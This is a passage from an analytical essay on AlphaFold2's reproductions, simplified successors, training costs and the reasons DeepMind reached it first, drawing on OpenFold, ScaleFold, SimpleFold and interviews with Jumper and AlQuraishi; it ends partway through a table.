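The team then trained new networks on random samples of the PDB, ranging from 17,000 chains down to 1,000. It left out self-distillation because AlphaFold2's predictions would have introduced information from the full PDB.

Trained on all the data, the network peaked at an lDDT of 0.83 after 20,000 updates. With 10,000 chains, under 8% of the total, it passed 0.81 within 7,000 updates, and with 1,000 chains it still reached 0.64.

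Ahdritz and colleagues compare that last score with the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 at CASP13 and conclude that AlphaFold2's design needs a hundred times less data than its predecessor. The comparison is shaky because the scores come from different sets of proteins (CAMEO and CASP13) and OpenFold had larger sequence collections to search. Ahdritz and colleagues also put the first AlphaFold's training set at "over 100,000" chains, but Senior and colleagues reported about 29,000 domains, which would make the ratio closer to thirty. The improvement is large either way, and it came from the design.

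The experiment reduced only the number of structures. Each network still had full alignments, which carry a lot of structural information by themselves, as Marks and colleagues showed in 2011. So the result doesn't mean that a design like AlphaFold2's would work from 1,000 examples on a problem without such an evolutionary record.

### Removing whole kinds of fold

A random sample of 1,000 chains still contains many kinds of protein. To test the network on unfamiliar shapes, the team used CATH, a catalogue that sorts protein domains by shape at several levels. Its classes separate domains that are mostly helices, mostly sheets or a mixture. Architectures divide each class by how the helices and sheets are arranged in space, and topologies also take account of how the chain connects them. The catalogue had 42 architectures and 1,385 topologies.

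The team held back some topologies or architectures for testing and trained networks, without templates, on smaller and smaller fractions of the rest. For the classes, it trained one network on mostly-helix proteins and another on mostly-sheet proteins. The table gives each network's mean lDDT on the same CAMEO proteins.

| Share of categories kept | Topologies | Architectures |
|---|---|---|
| All that remained | 0.806 | 0.795 |
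| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

The mostly-helix network scored 0.689 and the mostly-sheet network 0.713.

Variety in the training data matters more than the number of chains. A network trained on a tenth of the topologies, about 6,400 chains, did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random. Even so, a network trained on only one protein architecture scored close to 0.6 on domains from other architectures.

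The class results are the most surprising, though each training set had over 15,000 chains and included a few examples of the missing pattern. The network trained mostly on helices did well on a rice protein made of helices. On a human protein made of sheets, it got the sheets wrong and added a small helix that doesn't exist. The network trained mostly on sheets made the opposite mistakes. Neither produced nonsense, and the first network often traced roughly the right path where a sheet should be.

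Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network mostly learns how local patterns in an alignment relate to local shapes, and doesn't memorise whole folds. They also think the size of the PDB hardly limits AlphaFold2.

If so, the growth of the PDB in the years before 2020 probably doesn't explain why the breakthrough came when it did. A much smaller archive would have been enough to train a good version of the network, provided the structures were varied, but it might not have been enough to invent the network in the first place. DeepMind chose among designs by testing them with the full PDB, and these experiments can't show whether a team with 10,000 structures would have found the same design.

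### Who built OpenFold, and who paid

OpenFold's 2024 paper has 34 authors, as many as AlphaFold2's. Fourteen list a university or medical school as their employer and 17 list a company. Seven of the 17 are at Nvidia, three at Microsoft, three at Prescient Design (part of the drug company Genentech), and one each at Stability AI and the biotechnology firms Cyrus, Outpace and Arzeda. The remaining three of the 34 are at the Flatiron Institute and two open research collectives, OpenBioML and EleutherAI.

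The companies' share of the work was smaller than their share of the author list. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Gustaf Ahdritz, of Columbia and Harvard, wrote the code, generated the data, trained the model and ran experiments. He, AlQuraishi and Nazim Bouatta of Harvard Medical School conceived and managed the project. The Flatiron Institute provided the computers for all the alignments and for the main training run.

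The companies' help was still substantial. Nvidia's engineers investigated the stuck runs, fixed what the paper calls critical bugs and added features. Microsoft's engineers wrote faster attention code. Nvidia and Stability AI also supplied computing for the experiments with smaller training sets and other variations. Four public agencies paid for much of the academics' time: the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy and the defence research agency DARPA. Two publicly funded supercomputing centres contributed machines.

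The biotechnology firms wanted to train specialised versions of the model for designing drugs and enzymes. Cyrus's chief executive, Lucas Nivon, told GeekWire in *Biotech startups join AWS and other partners in open source project* that it made no sense for each of them to repeat the same work. The firms formed a non-profit consortium with Prescient Design and AlQuraishi's laboratory in February 2022, a month after DeepMind opened its weights to commercial use. Amazon's cloud division hosts the data free of charge. According to OpenFold, the consortium had 24 member companies and two academic laboratories by April 2025. Its later work includes OpenFold3, which *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* in Science News describes as a reconstruction of DeepMind's AlphaFold3.

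The original OpenFold counts as an academic project in its leadership, core programming and main source of computing, but it had more support than one laboratory would get from an ordinary grant. A wealthy non-profit institute covered the largest costs, and professional engineers from the GPU manufacturer helped get the training to work. AlQuraishi had also studied the design for a couple of months before the AlphaFold2 paper came out, because he was one of its reviewers. Even with those advantages and a working copy of AlphaFold2 to check against, the team took 11 months to release a trained model.

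## Other retrainings and simpler successors

Besides the OpenFold team, at least four other groups wrote the training code that DeepMind had withheld. They did this between December 2021 and April 2024, mainly to make training faster. Other researchers changed the design. Some replaced the alignment, and Apple later removed almost everything that DeepMind had built specifically for proteins.

### Four more versions of the training code

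Uni-Fold came first. BestHub's *How Uni‑Fold + Alibaba PAI Boost Protein Structure Prediction to 6.6k Amino Acids* dates its first version to December 2021, five months after DeepMind's release and six months before OpenFold's trained model. DP Technology's project page, *Uni-Fold-JAX*, describes it as a modified copy of DeepMind's code that can also train the network. The other three are *FastFold* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), *HelixFold* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2022), and *ScaleFold* (Zhu, Nowaczynski and colleagues, 2024).

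| System | Builder | Date | Hardware | Training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-Fold | DP Technology | December 2021, new version August 2022 | — | About 4 days (new version) | Similar to AlphaFold2 or better on recent PDB structures |
| FastFold | HPC-AI Technology, HeliXon and three universities | March 2022 | 256 A100 GPUs, then 512 | 2.8 days | Speed tests only |
| HelixFold | Baidu | July 2022 | 128 A100 GPUs | 7.5 days | GDT_TS of 86.6 on CAMEO proteins, against 86.8 for AlphaFold2 |
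| ScaleFold | Nvidia | April 2024 | Up to 2,080 H100 GPUs | Under 10 hours, first stage only | lDDT of 0.9 over alpha carbons |

HelixFold has the best evidence of matching AlphaFold2. Its team trained a full network and compared the two programs on 371 CAMEO proteins and 87 CASP14 domains. HelixFold's lDDT was 0.793 on the CASP14 domains, against 0.802 for AlphaFold2. The figures for Uni-Fold come from an article promoting a cloud service that runs it, so they deserve less weight.

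No university produced any of the four systems alone. Three each came from a single company, and FastFold came from researchers at two companies and at the National University of Singapore, the University of California, San Diego, and Xi'an Jiaotong University. Companies had commercial reasons to do this work. HelixFold runs on Baidu's own software framework, and ScaleFold set a record on Nvidia's newest chips.

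### Why training was slow

AlphaFold2's network is small, but a single training step involves over 150,000 operations. Most are so small that the GPU spends more time moving data than calculating. Cheng and colleagues found that matrix multiplication, the work GPUs do best, took only 14.7% of the time on an A100. All three speed papers therefore merge small operations into larger ones. HelixFold merges the network's 4,630 parameter arrays in a similar way, and together the two changes made the first stage 2.2 times as fast.

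The number of proteins in each update also limited how many GPUs a laboratory could use. DeepMind used 128 proteins, and Zhu and colleagues report that training fails above 256. With one protein per GPU, a laboratory with a thousand GPUs could not use most of them. FastFold can use more by dividing each protein's tables among several GPUs, and HelixFold can put the alignment table on one GPU and the pair table on another. Nvidia's team also found that about a tenth of the batches took far longer to prepare than the rest and left GPUs idle, so ScaleFold trains on whichever batch is ready.

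Splitting the work on one protein across several GPUs saves time but uses more computing in total. Eight H100s working on one protein are only 2.8 times as fast as one H100. With more GPUs, HelixFold's training time falls from 7.5 days to 5.3, but the GPU-hours rise from about 23,200 to 40,100. ScaleFold's record run used up to 20,800 GPU-hours, so it is a poor guide to the least computing that training requires.

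### What one training run costs

The first stage of training uses 10 million samples, which take 78,125 updates at 128 proteins per update. In the set-up that needs the fewest GPU-hours, ScaleFold runs one protein on each of 128 H100s and takes 1.80 seconds per update. The first stage therefore needs 1.80 × 78,125 × 128 / 3,600 = 5,000 GPU-hours. The same method gives the FastFold and HelixFold figures below.

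| System | Accelerator | First stage (hours) | Second stage (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2, 2021 | TPUv3 core | 21,500 | 12,300 | 33,800 |
| FastFold, 2022 | A100 | 13,800 | 6,900 | 20,700 |
| HelixFold, 2022 | A100 | 16,200 | 6,900 | 23,200 |
| ScaleFold, 2024 | H100 | 5,000 | 4,200 (estimate) | 9,200 |

By this estimate, the cost of a run fell by a factor of about 3.7 in three years. The saving in the first stage came from both a newer chip and faster software. Nvidia measured the unimproved OpenFold code at 6.76 seconds per update on A100s and 4.07 on H100s, which is 1.7 times as fast. ScaleFold's software made training another 2.3 times as fast.

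The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- ScaleFold's authors did not report a second stage. The 4,200 hours are FastFold's figure divided by 1.66, the gain from the newer chip, with no further improvement in software.
- The network needs no more samples than DeepMind used. ScaleFold's record run, with larger batches, used 12 to 15 million in the first stage.
- An hour on any of the three accelerators counts as one hour, although an H100 does far more work in that time than a TPUv3 core.
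- The total leaves out failed runs, the extra structures for self-distillation and the search for alignments. ScaleFold's team used the OpenFold team's free alignments.

Real runs also take more GPU time than these calculations suggest. Baidu's and FastFold's researchers timed OpenFold's code and projected about 33,300 and 25,800 GPU-hours, respectively, but the actual run took about 50,000. OpenFold's additional third stage would explain only about 3,000 hours of the difference. If the same applies to ScaleFold, a complete run might need nearly 20,000 H100-hours, which would cost less than $60,000 at an assumed $3 per hour.

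Newer models take more compute to train, which offsets much of this saving. *STORM* (2026) reports that OpenFold3-preview 2, which predicts complexes as AlphaFold3 does, was trained for 14 days on 256 H100s. That is 86,016 GPU-hours, over nine times the estimate for AlphaFold2. Engineers are still speeding up the slow steps. For example, *TurboPairFormer* (2026) describes faster code for triangle attention.

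### Replacing the alignment with a language model

In 2022 Meta's ESMFold and HeliXon's OmegaFold predicted structures without an alignment. Both use a protein language model, a network trained to fill in hidden letters in millions of separate protein sequences. In the invented alignment used earlier to explain coevolution, a K at position 2 goes with an E at position 6. A network that learns to predict the E from the K has learned the same coupling and stores it in its weights, so it can work from one sequence without searching a database.

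In *High-resolution de novo structure prediction from primary sequence*, a talk on OmegaFold, Peng (2022) gave a more fundamental reason to drop the alignment: a protein folds in nature from its own sequence, so predicting its shape shouldn't require evolutionary information. He also pointed out that some proteins, such as fast-evolving antibodies, have few usable relatives to align.

The argument shows that prediction from one sequence is possible in principle, but a language model learns from the same evolutionary record used to build alignments, rather than learning the physics that folds a protein in a cell. Its main advantage is speed, because it learns from that record once, during training, whereas AlphaFold2 has to search for relatives of every new protein.

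Both programs took a lot from AlphaFold2. ESMFold keeps the pair table, the triangle updates and the structure module, and it uses OpenFold's code for the last of these. Meta's researchers also trained it on about 12 million structures predicted by AlphaFold2. OmegaFold has its own version of the pair network and adapts invariant point attention, but its developers trained it on experimental structures, so it draws more on AlphaFold2's design than on its predictions. *Solvent* (2023) notes that the alignment-free predictors, like AlphaFold2, were released without training code.

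In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran these programs and their own on 183 proteins from CAMEO and 70 from CASP14. The table gives each program's average scores.

| Program | Needs an alignment? | TM-score, CAMEO | TM-score, CASP14 | GDT_TS, CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 | 78.3 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | Yes | 0.864 | 0.802 | 74.0 |
| SimpleFold, largest version | No | 0.837 | 0.720 | 63.9 |
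| ESMFold | No | 0.853 | 0.701 | 62.2 |
| OmegaFold | No | 0.805 | 0.693 | 62.5 |
| RoseTTAFold | Yes | 0.780 | 0.654 | 56.2 |

AlphaFold2 scores lower here than in the competition, partly because the test used whole chains instead of separate domains and gave it no templates.

ESMFold nearly matches AlphaFold2 on the CAMEO proteins but falls far behind on the harder CASP14 set. The alignment is therefore unnecessary for many proteins but still needed for the CASP14 proteins, which made AlphaFold2 famous. In the same table, RoseTTAFold2 ties with AlphaFold2 on the CAMEO proteins but is about four GDT_TS points behind on CASP14.

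On 77 proteins without known relatives, AlphaFold2 had the highest GDT_TS, at 74.7, compared with 72.8 for SimpleFold and 70.0 for ESMFold. SimpleFold had a higher lDDT than AlphaFold2, at 0.651 compared with 0.618. Language models should have their greatest advantage on such proteins, because AlphaFold2 has no alignment to use, but neither result suggests that they no longer need evolutionary data.

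### SimpleFold drops the geometry

SimpleFold simplifies AlphaFold2's design much further than ESMFold does. It consists of ordinary transformer blocks of the kind used to generate images, and a language model from Meta supplies information about the sequence. It has no alignment, pair table or triangle updates, and no layers that build in the effect of rotating a protein.

The network learns by flow matching, a way of turning random noise into a structure. In training, the program mixes the true atom positions x with random positions ε:

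xₜ = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

At t = 0 the atoms are in random positions, and at t = 1 they are in the correct ones. In between, the network receives a mixture of the two and predicts the direction x − ε, from the noise ε to the true structure x. If an atom's true coordinate is 10 and its random one is 2, the halfway mixture is 6 and the correct answer is +8. To predict a new protein, SimpleFold starts from noise and follows the network's directions in a few hundred small steps. Each training structure is rotated at random, so the network learns about rotation from examples. A second training term is modelled on lDDT.

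The largest version of SimpleFold reaches 97% of AlphaFold2's TM-score on the CAMEO proteins and 85% on CASP14. It has 3 billion parameters, over thirty times as many as AlphaFold2, and depends on a language model of the same size. The version with 100 million parameters, which is close to AlphaFold2 in size, has a TM-score of only 0.611 on CASP14. AlphaFold2's specialized components therefore give it an accuracy that a plain network needs far more parameters to approach.

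The simpler design isn't always faster either. For a protein of 256 amino acids, the largest SimpleFold takes 37 seconds on an H100 with its standard 500 steps, while AlphaFold2's network takes 8 seconds. At 1,024 amino acids they take about the same time, though AlphaFold2 also needs time for its alignment search.

SimpleFold relies on earlier models most for its training data. The largest version learned from about 160,000 experimental structures and nearly 9 million structures predicted by AlphaFold2 or ESMFold. To address the possible objection that SimpleFold merely copies these models, Wang and colleagues trained a medium-sized version without AlphaFold2 or ESMFold predictions. They trained a first network only on the PDB, used its predictions to train a second, and repeated the process once more.

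| Training data for the medium-sized SimpleFold | TM-score, CAMEO | TM-score, CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| PDB only | 0.785 | 0.606 |
| PDB and its own predictions, after two rounds | 0.805 | 0.649 |
| PDB and others' predictions | 0.829 | 0.680 |

This partly answers the objection. A general-purpose network can learn to predict structures without AlphaFold2's output, and training on its own predictions recovers about half of the accuracy it loses by doing so. But it then performs roughly like the first RoseTTAFold, even with a language model that didn't exist in 2020. Nothing here suggests that DeepMind could have reached the same accuracy without the specialised design.

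### Which parts later designs keep

Other researchers have removed fewer components and lost less accuracy. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) drops triangle attention but keeps triangle multiplication, and its models train 1.5 times as fast. In *Protenix-Mini*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that some blocks in Protenix, an open model based on AlphaFold3, contribute nothing to the final structure. In *MiniFold*, Wohlwend, Reveiz and colleagues (2025) redesigned the Evoformer and used a lighter structure module. Their program is competitive with ESMFold and up to 20 times faster to train and run, though they also trained it on AlphaFold2's predictions.

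The pair table has been harder to remove. *SeedFold* (2025) identifies the size of each cell in the table as the main limit on what current networks can represent, and expands each cell from 128 numbers to 512. It also treats the structure module's task, converting the network's internal representation into 3D coordinates, as fairly easy. That fits DeepMind's finding that removing invariant point attention did little harm.

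Uni-Fold and HelixFold show that other teams could repeat a published design within about a year, and ScaleFold shows that repeating it has become cheap. The later, simpler designs show that some parts of AlphaFold2 were never essential. DeepMind couldn't have known in 2020 which parts those were, or whether any design would reach such accuracy. The teams that simplified the design had AlphaFold2 to compare against, and most could also train on its predictions.

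AI agents have now begun to search for better designs. *AgentFold* (2026) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a small version of ESMFold, write the code, train each variant and use the results to choose the next change. It tried about 80 variants in roughly 5,000 GPU-hours, or 60 each. Training on only 1,000 protein chains reduced the compute needed but left the starting network with an lDDT of just 0.232. The best variant reached 0.285, while its average TM-score barely changed, from 0.648 to 0.652. The agents chose variants using the same proteins on which the paper reports these gains, so the gains are probably overstated. The system also started from a design that already worked, so its low compute use doesn't indicate how much DeepMind needed to find one.

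## What gave DeepMind its lead

Training a model with AlphaFold2's design is cheap now that DeepMind has published it. Finding the design was much harder, and people who know the system well disagree about why DeepMind found it first. AlQuraishi has written the most about this, but he isn't neutral. He competed against the first AlphaFold at CASP13, reviewed the AlphaFold2 papers before publication, and leads OpenFold. Outeiral was a doctoral student in structural bioinformatics when he gave his explanation. The fullest inside account comes from Jumper, who shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Baker won the other half.

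### Public data

In *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, a talk to start-up founders, Jumper names data, compute and research as the ingredients of any machine-learning project. He rules out data as an explanation for DeepMind's lead because every group had the same protein structures. The public archives of those structures do explain how a company with almost no background in biology could enter the field. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi gives part of the credit to the Structural Genomics Initiative, a large programme to determine protein structures.

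New data doesn't explain much of the improvement from the first AlphaFold to AlphaFold2 either. Both systems trained on exactly the same data, Jumper says in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), an interview recorded before he announced his move to Anthropic. The team kept the newer structures for testing. His claim can only cover experimental structures, because AlphaFold2 also trained on its own predictions.

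The sequence collections had grown in the meantime. AlphaFold2 loses about 6 GDT points without the two large metagenomic collections, and Jumper puts the difference between the two systems at roughly 30. New sequences might therefore account for a fifth of the improvement, and DeepMind's rivals could search the same collections.

Jumper also cites the OpenFold team's estimate that AlphaFold2's design was worth a hundredfold increase in data. Even if the true figure is closer to thirtyfold, the PDB would take over three centuries to grow that much at the rate he mentions, 12,000 new structures a year.

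### Compute

Outeiral argues in *AlphaFold 2 is here* that academics lacked the resources to build AlphaFold2 even if they had had similar ideas. DeepMind trained it on 128 processor cores, far more than most academics could hope for. Friends at Google told him that individual employees there often have access to as many. He also stresses the trial and error behind the design. He asks how DeepMind's computing power compared with that of all the other CASP14 entrants combined, but DeepMind has not published the figures needed to answer this.

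AlQuraishi drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same paper. He writes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that he had expected DeepMind to brute-force calculations that other groups would have had to avoid, but found that the team was careful with computing power. For example, if attention let every cell in the alignment table exchange information with every other cell, a table of 500 sequences and 256 positions would need 128,000², or about 16 billion, comparisons. AlphaFold2 compares cells only along rows and then only down columns, which takes about 97 million comparisons, or about 170 times fewer. Training on short fragments and learning only from the last recycling pass reduce computation further.

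DeepMind's hardware had limits too. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that recycling was partly a way to give the network more layers when a GPU had run out of memory, since running the same layers again takes no extra memory.

Most of the disagreement arises because people are describing different stages of the work. AlQuraishi is describing the finished system, which his own team later retrained on 44 GPUs. Outeiral is mainly describing the search that led to it. Jumper partly agrees with both. He says that academics could have done the final training run, but that most of the resources went into ideas that didn't work. He estimates that nine out of ten ideas fail even for a very productive researcher.

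A larger cluster can save years in a long search for a design like AlphaFold2's. Jumper compares AlphaFold2 to a baseball team that wins with 18 doubles instead of one or two home runs. Suppose the design needed 18 successful ideas and only one idea in ten worked, so researchers had to test 180. If each test took 1,500 GPU-hours, which is what OpenFold needed to get most of its accuracy, the tests would take 270,000 GPU-hours in total. That is almost four years on eight GPUs but three months on 128. The 18 is a figure of speech, and many tests can be much smaller, so the total could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but 128 GPUs would still be sixteen times as fast as eight.

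AlQuraishi's own experience fits this. An academic group could spend years on a component before learning how little it contributed, and his had spent two years refining structures with equivariant networks. He writes that the networks' heavy computing requirements slowed the work. DeepMind had a version by October 2018, tried to improve it, found that this didn't make AlphaFold more accurate, and moved on to other parts. Its later tests showed that equivariance accounts for only two or three of the 30 points.

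Computing power was no use without the right approach, though. Before his doctorate, Jumper worked at D. E. Shaw Research (named as his employer in the Gairdner Foundation's *John Jumper*), which had custom chips for simulating how proteins move, but such simulations still took too much computing to predict most structures. Baker's group did much better than trRosetta with eight GPUs after learning from DeepMind's talk which ideas to pursue, so a good hint can replace a great deal of computing.

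### Software engineering

AlQuraishi thinks professional software engineering will be the hardest of DeepMind's strengths for universities to copy. He had complained in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that academic laboratories employ almost no research engineers at competitive salaries, although industrial laboratories depend on them to train large systems. A government can buy processors for universities with one large grant, but engineers need long-term jobs at salaries that compete with Google's, and laboratories funded by project grants can offer few of those.

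He wrote this in July 2021, and his experience with OpenFold later supported it. Even with DeepMind's paper and code, the OpenFold team relied on Nvidia's engineers to fix critical bugs.

Universities can still produce good software. Baker's laboratory began developing Rosetta in the late 1990s, and researchers around the world have extended it since. The laboratory later built RoseTTAFold with a team of six.

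Engineering is also hard to separate from research. Outeiral credits DeepMind's success to superb engineering, by which he largely means long experimentation with the details of the network. Jumper calls the same activity research and says that this is where DeepMind differed from everyone else. In the slides for his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024), Jumper asks which parts of AlphaFold2 mattered and answers, "All of it", listing parts from data engineering to the starting values of the weights.

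In one of his examples, a version of the network used both attention and convolution on the table of pairs. A colleague deleted the convolution layers, and the smaller network was more accurate. Replacing convolution with a standard transformer, however, made little difference by itself.

Outsiders tended to credit specific features of AlphaFold2. After the CASP14 talk, AlQuraishi ranked the use of the raw alignment first among its new ideas, but according to Jumper, going back to precomputed correlations lowers the score by only a point or two. Even removing recycling and invariant point attention together, the most harmful change in DeepMind's tests, lowered the score by only 12 to 15 points, about half the gap between AlphaFold2 and the first AlphaFold.

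Jumper is praising his own team's work here, but the published tests support him. If many medium-sized improvements made the difference, hiring engineers would help universities only when the engineers worked closely with people who had good ideas about proteins for them to test.

### The people

AlQuraishi thinks the team's members mattered more than any other factor. He argues that they weren't interchangeable and that a different group inside DeepMind would probably have had a different result.

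The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account supports him. After CASP13, Hassabis's team kept working on AlphaFold until it reached a dead end. Jumper, a fairly new employee, had ideas for changing the system, and DeepMind promoted him to lead the work with Hassabis.

Jumper's slides make the change look less sudden. By about October 2018, before the CASP13 results, the team had fed the first AlphaFold's distograms into an early structure module. The combination scored about 2 GDT points lower than the published system, but it strongly suggested that a network could predict structures directly.

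Universities had trained both leaders. Hassabis received his doctorate from University College London in 2009. Jumper had a master's degree in physics from Cambridge and had given up a physics doctorate before he joined D. E. Shaw Research. UChicago News' *How an ‘accidental chemist’ honed his approach at UChicago on the way* describes his next step, a chemistry doctorate under Karl Freed and Tobin Sosnick at the University of Chicago. Jumper knew no chemistry when he arrived at their joint laboratory, which combined theory with experiments. He no longer had access to D. E. Shaw's specialized hardware, so he turned to machine learning to simulate folding with less computing. That experience may have contributed to the efficiency that AlQuraishi admired in AlphaFold2.

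The first AlphaFold also had direct academic help. David T. Jones, who had published the contact-prediction program PSICOV in 2012, co-authored its paper.

Jumper's career is a reason to doubt that talent alone was enough. In six years at Chicago, he wrote a folding simulator that researchers still use. About three years after joining DeepMind, he led the team that won CASP14. The comparison is imperfect because at Chicago he studied how proteins fold and wasn't trying to predict their final shape, and because deep learning and the sequence collections improved greatly in between. But he achieved far more on structure prediction once he had DeepMind's computers and colleagues.

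The team also changed between the two systems. Jumper's slides credit 19 people with the first AlphaFold and 34 with the second, and only 11 names are on both lists. DeepMind evidently could add many people to the project without harming it. This doesn't refute AlQuraishi, because the newcomers may have been just as hard to replace.

Other groups had some of the same ideas, such as predicting distances and training on masked alignments, but none combined them all. AlQuraishi's claim is therefore more convincing about the combination than about any single idea. Nobody can test it, though, because no second team had the same resources and goal.

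### Full-time staff and shared credit

AlQuraishi considers organisation the key factor after the people. DeepMind's researchers had few administrative duties and could work on one problem for years. A university laboratory constantly loses students and postdocs, as it should, because its main purpose is to train them.

Academics also have to build individual reputations, which is hard to do while spending years on a small part of somebody else's system. The AlphaFold2 paper credits more than half of its authors equally, a practice AlQuraishi considers foreign to universities.

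This probably mattered most when DeepMind abandoned a winning system. For a while after the first AlphaFold, the team tried to predict structures without any evolutionary information. It wanted to build physics into the network, and Jumper says the attempt also forced the team to throw away programs it had carefully tuned. The team then started again on the evolutionary data with a network that learned to fill in missing parts of an alignment, which outperformed the earlier work almost at once. Baker's and Zhang's groups entered CASP14 with extended versions of their existing systems. A doctoral student who needs a publication takes a serious risk by spending a year on a new system that may score worse than the old one.

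Baker's explanation is more about methods than organisation. He says in Nobel Prize's *David Baker* that his group had spent many years on physics-based methods, and that AlphaFold2 was a "wake up call" about the power of deep learning. His laboratory was already using deep learning, having helped to create trRosetta a year earlier, but he evidently hadn't expected it to achieve so much so soon.

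Baker's laboratory is also the best counterexample to AlQuraishi's picture of academic life. In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with David Baker*, Baker describes a large group that shares its advances completely. Baek, then a postdoc there, told Endpoints News in *'They have shown that this is not some impossible thing'* that DeepMind's announcement made her feel as if she had just lost her job. She went on to lead RoseTTAFold. An academic group can work together on one system, at least when a rival has just shown that the effort will succeed.

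### Secrecy and CASP's two-year rhythm

AlQuraishi doesn't want universities to become copies of DeepMind. He thinks a focused team of professionals is good at answering questions but not at asking them, and that asking them is the interesting part of most biology. According to him, Hassabis has said that DeepMind likes problems with clear objectives and measures of success. CASP had made structure prediction such a problem.

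The same competition may have slowed the academics down. AlQuraishi argued in 2018 that groups kept their discoveries to themselves until each round of CASP ended, so the field shared what it had learned only once every two years. Machine-learning researchers usually share results within months. He estimated that academics working on the problem numbered in the low hundreds and that DeepMind's team had about ten people, but those ten could presumably share everything as they worked. In 2018, Xu and Zhang had complementary halves of a strong system but did not combine them.

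His remedy was to publish more between rounds, with open code and tests on standard public datasets. He had built one such dataset, ProteinNet. CAMEO's weekly test also helps, but he considers many of its targets too easy.

Secrecy explains DeepMind's win at CASP13 in 2018 better than its win at CASP14 in 2020. DeepMind had described the first AlphaFold openly at CASP13, and trRosetta was available months before CASP14 began. Every group could build on the best published methods, yet AlphaFold2 won by a far larger margin than the first AlphaFold had.

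DeepMind was no more open than its rivals. Jumper applied for a job there after hearing rumours of a secret protein project, and AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's CASP14 talk fell short of academic standards. The company could use everything the universities published, while its own unfinished work circulated only internally. If academics had shared more between CASP rounds, they would have helped DeepMind as well as one another.

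### Why the drug companies stayed out

AlQuraishi's harshest criticism in 2018 was of the drug companies. Protein structures matter far more to their business than to Google's, and some of them own private collections of crystal structures that rival or exceed the PDB for certain protein families. Yet they had spent almost nothing on structure prediction, and a newcomer with virtually no experience of molecular science overtook them. He blamed research departments that focused only on individual drug projects, and a culture that drove away the best machine-learning graduates. He wrote that it would be absurd for a drug company to beat the technology industry at image recognition, because technology companies pay for basic research on such problems.

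The companies have a reasonable defence, much of which AlQuraishi himself gave two years later. Protein structures help at an early stage of drug development, and most of the cost comes later. Chemists also often need to know, to within less than an ångström, how a protein binds a small molecule, but AlphaFold2 predicted only the protein's structure. AlQuraishi explained that he had never expected quick applications, but that a serious programme of basic research would have attracted talented people who could then have helped the rest of the company.

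Later events support both sides. Kahn (2025) reports in *Five years on, Google DeepMind’s AlphaFold shows why science may be AI’s* that AlphaFold's effect on drug discovery is still hard to assess. But Novartis and Eli Lilly now have partnerships with Isomorphic, DeepMind's drug-design spinoff, and no company other than Isomorphic and Google may use AlphaFold 3. Drug companies that want such a tool have to find a partner, rely on an open reconstruction such as OpenFold3, or build their own.

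The drug companies' absence also bears on the other explanations for DeepMind's lead. A large drug company could have paid for the computers and the engineers, and some had extra data as well, but none is known to have put a team on the general problem for years without expecting a product at the end. AlQuraishi points out that public money for such grand challenges tends to be spread over many groups. DeepMind kept one team on the problem for about four years, despite the risk. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on science, told Kahn that the project could have failed in many ways.

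## How much sooner AlphaFold2 came, and what the time was worth

DeepMind took a risk that others had declined to take, and by late 2020 it had a program that nobody else could match. How much time this saved depends on when another group would have built an equally accurate program, and on how much of DeepMind's work we assume never happened.

### Three histories without AlphaFold2

Without DeepMind, academics would also have lacked the first AlphaFold. AlQuraishi suggested in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that they might have combined Xu's distances with Zhang's folding program, though perhaps not until CASP14 in 2020. If so, the first AlphaFold alone advanced the field by up to two years.

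The best comparison for judging AlphaFold2 is a world in which DeepMind stopped after the first AlphaFold, because that removes only AlphaFold2. Academics would still have learned from the first AlphaFold and built trRosetta.

If DeepMind had built AlphaFold2 in secret and stayed out of CASP14, other scientists would have known no more than if the company had stopped working on protein structure prediction in 2018. If it had won CASP14, given its talk and then published nothing, they would have known that the problem could be solved and roughly how. They were in that position from December 2020 to July 2021, and used what they knew to develop RoseTTAFold.

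RoseTTAFold is therefore good evidence of what would have happened if DeepMind had announced AlphaFold2 and never published it, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if nobody had heard of AlphaFold2.

### The argument from RoseTTAFold's speed

The argument that universities were close to AlphaFold2 in 2020 runs as follows:

1. Within about six and a half months of DeepMind's talk, six people with eight GPUs had built RoseTTAFold.
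2. RoseTTAFold was almost as accurate as AlphaFold2.
3. The group had no code or paper to copy, so it did most of the work itself.
4. It would have done the same work at about the same time without the talk.
5. Academics were therefore less than a year behind DeepMind.

The speed is documented, and the group worked out most of its network's details alone. The claim about accuracy is too strong, because the group did not match AlphaFold2's accuracy until 2023, after reading DeepMind's paper. The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the talk made no difference.

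The group learned at CASP14 that the goal was reachable. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi distinguishes engineering problems from scientific ones. An engineering problem may take enormous resources, but engineers know what has to be done. Nobody knows in advance how to solve a scientific problem, and finding out may take a year or a century. He thinks structure prediction was a scientific problem until AlphaFold2 showed that a solution existed. Baker's and Zhang's groups had good reason to keep improving their existing programs before CASP14, but afterwards a redesign was the obvious choice.

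The group also learned five design ideas. If only one idea in ten works, as Jumper estimates, the group would otherwise have had to try about 50. At 1,500 GPU-hours each, those trials would take about 13 months on eight GPUs. Adding that to the six and a half months the group actually took gives more than a year and a half for a program only as accurate as RoseTTAFold, though smaller trials or good guesses would shorten the 13 months a lot.

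### What other groups were already building

Baker's group might not have needed the talk for all five ideas, because people outside DeepMind were already working on most of them.

| Idea in DeepMind's talk | Work outside DeepMind | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from the alignment itself | rawMSA (2019), Facebook's MSA Transformer (2021) | Predicted contacts but not whole structures |
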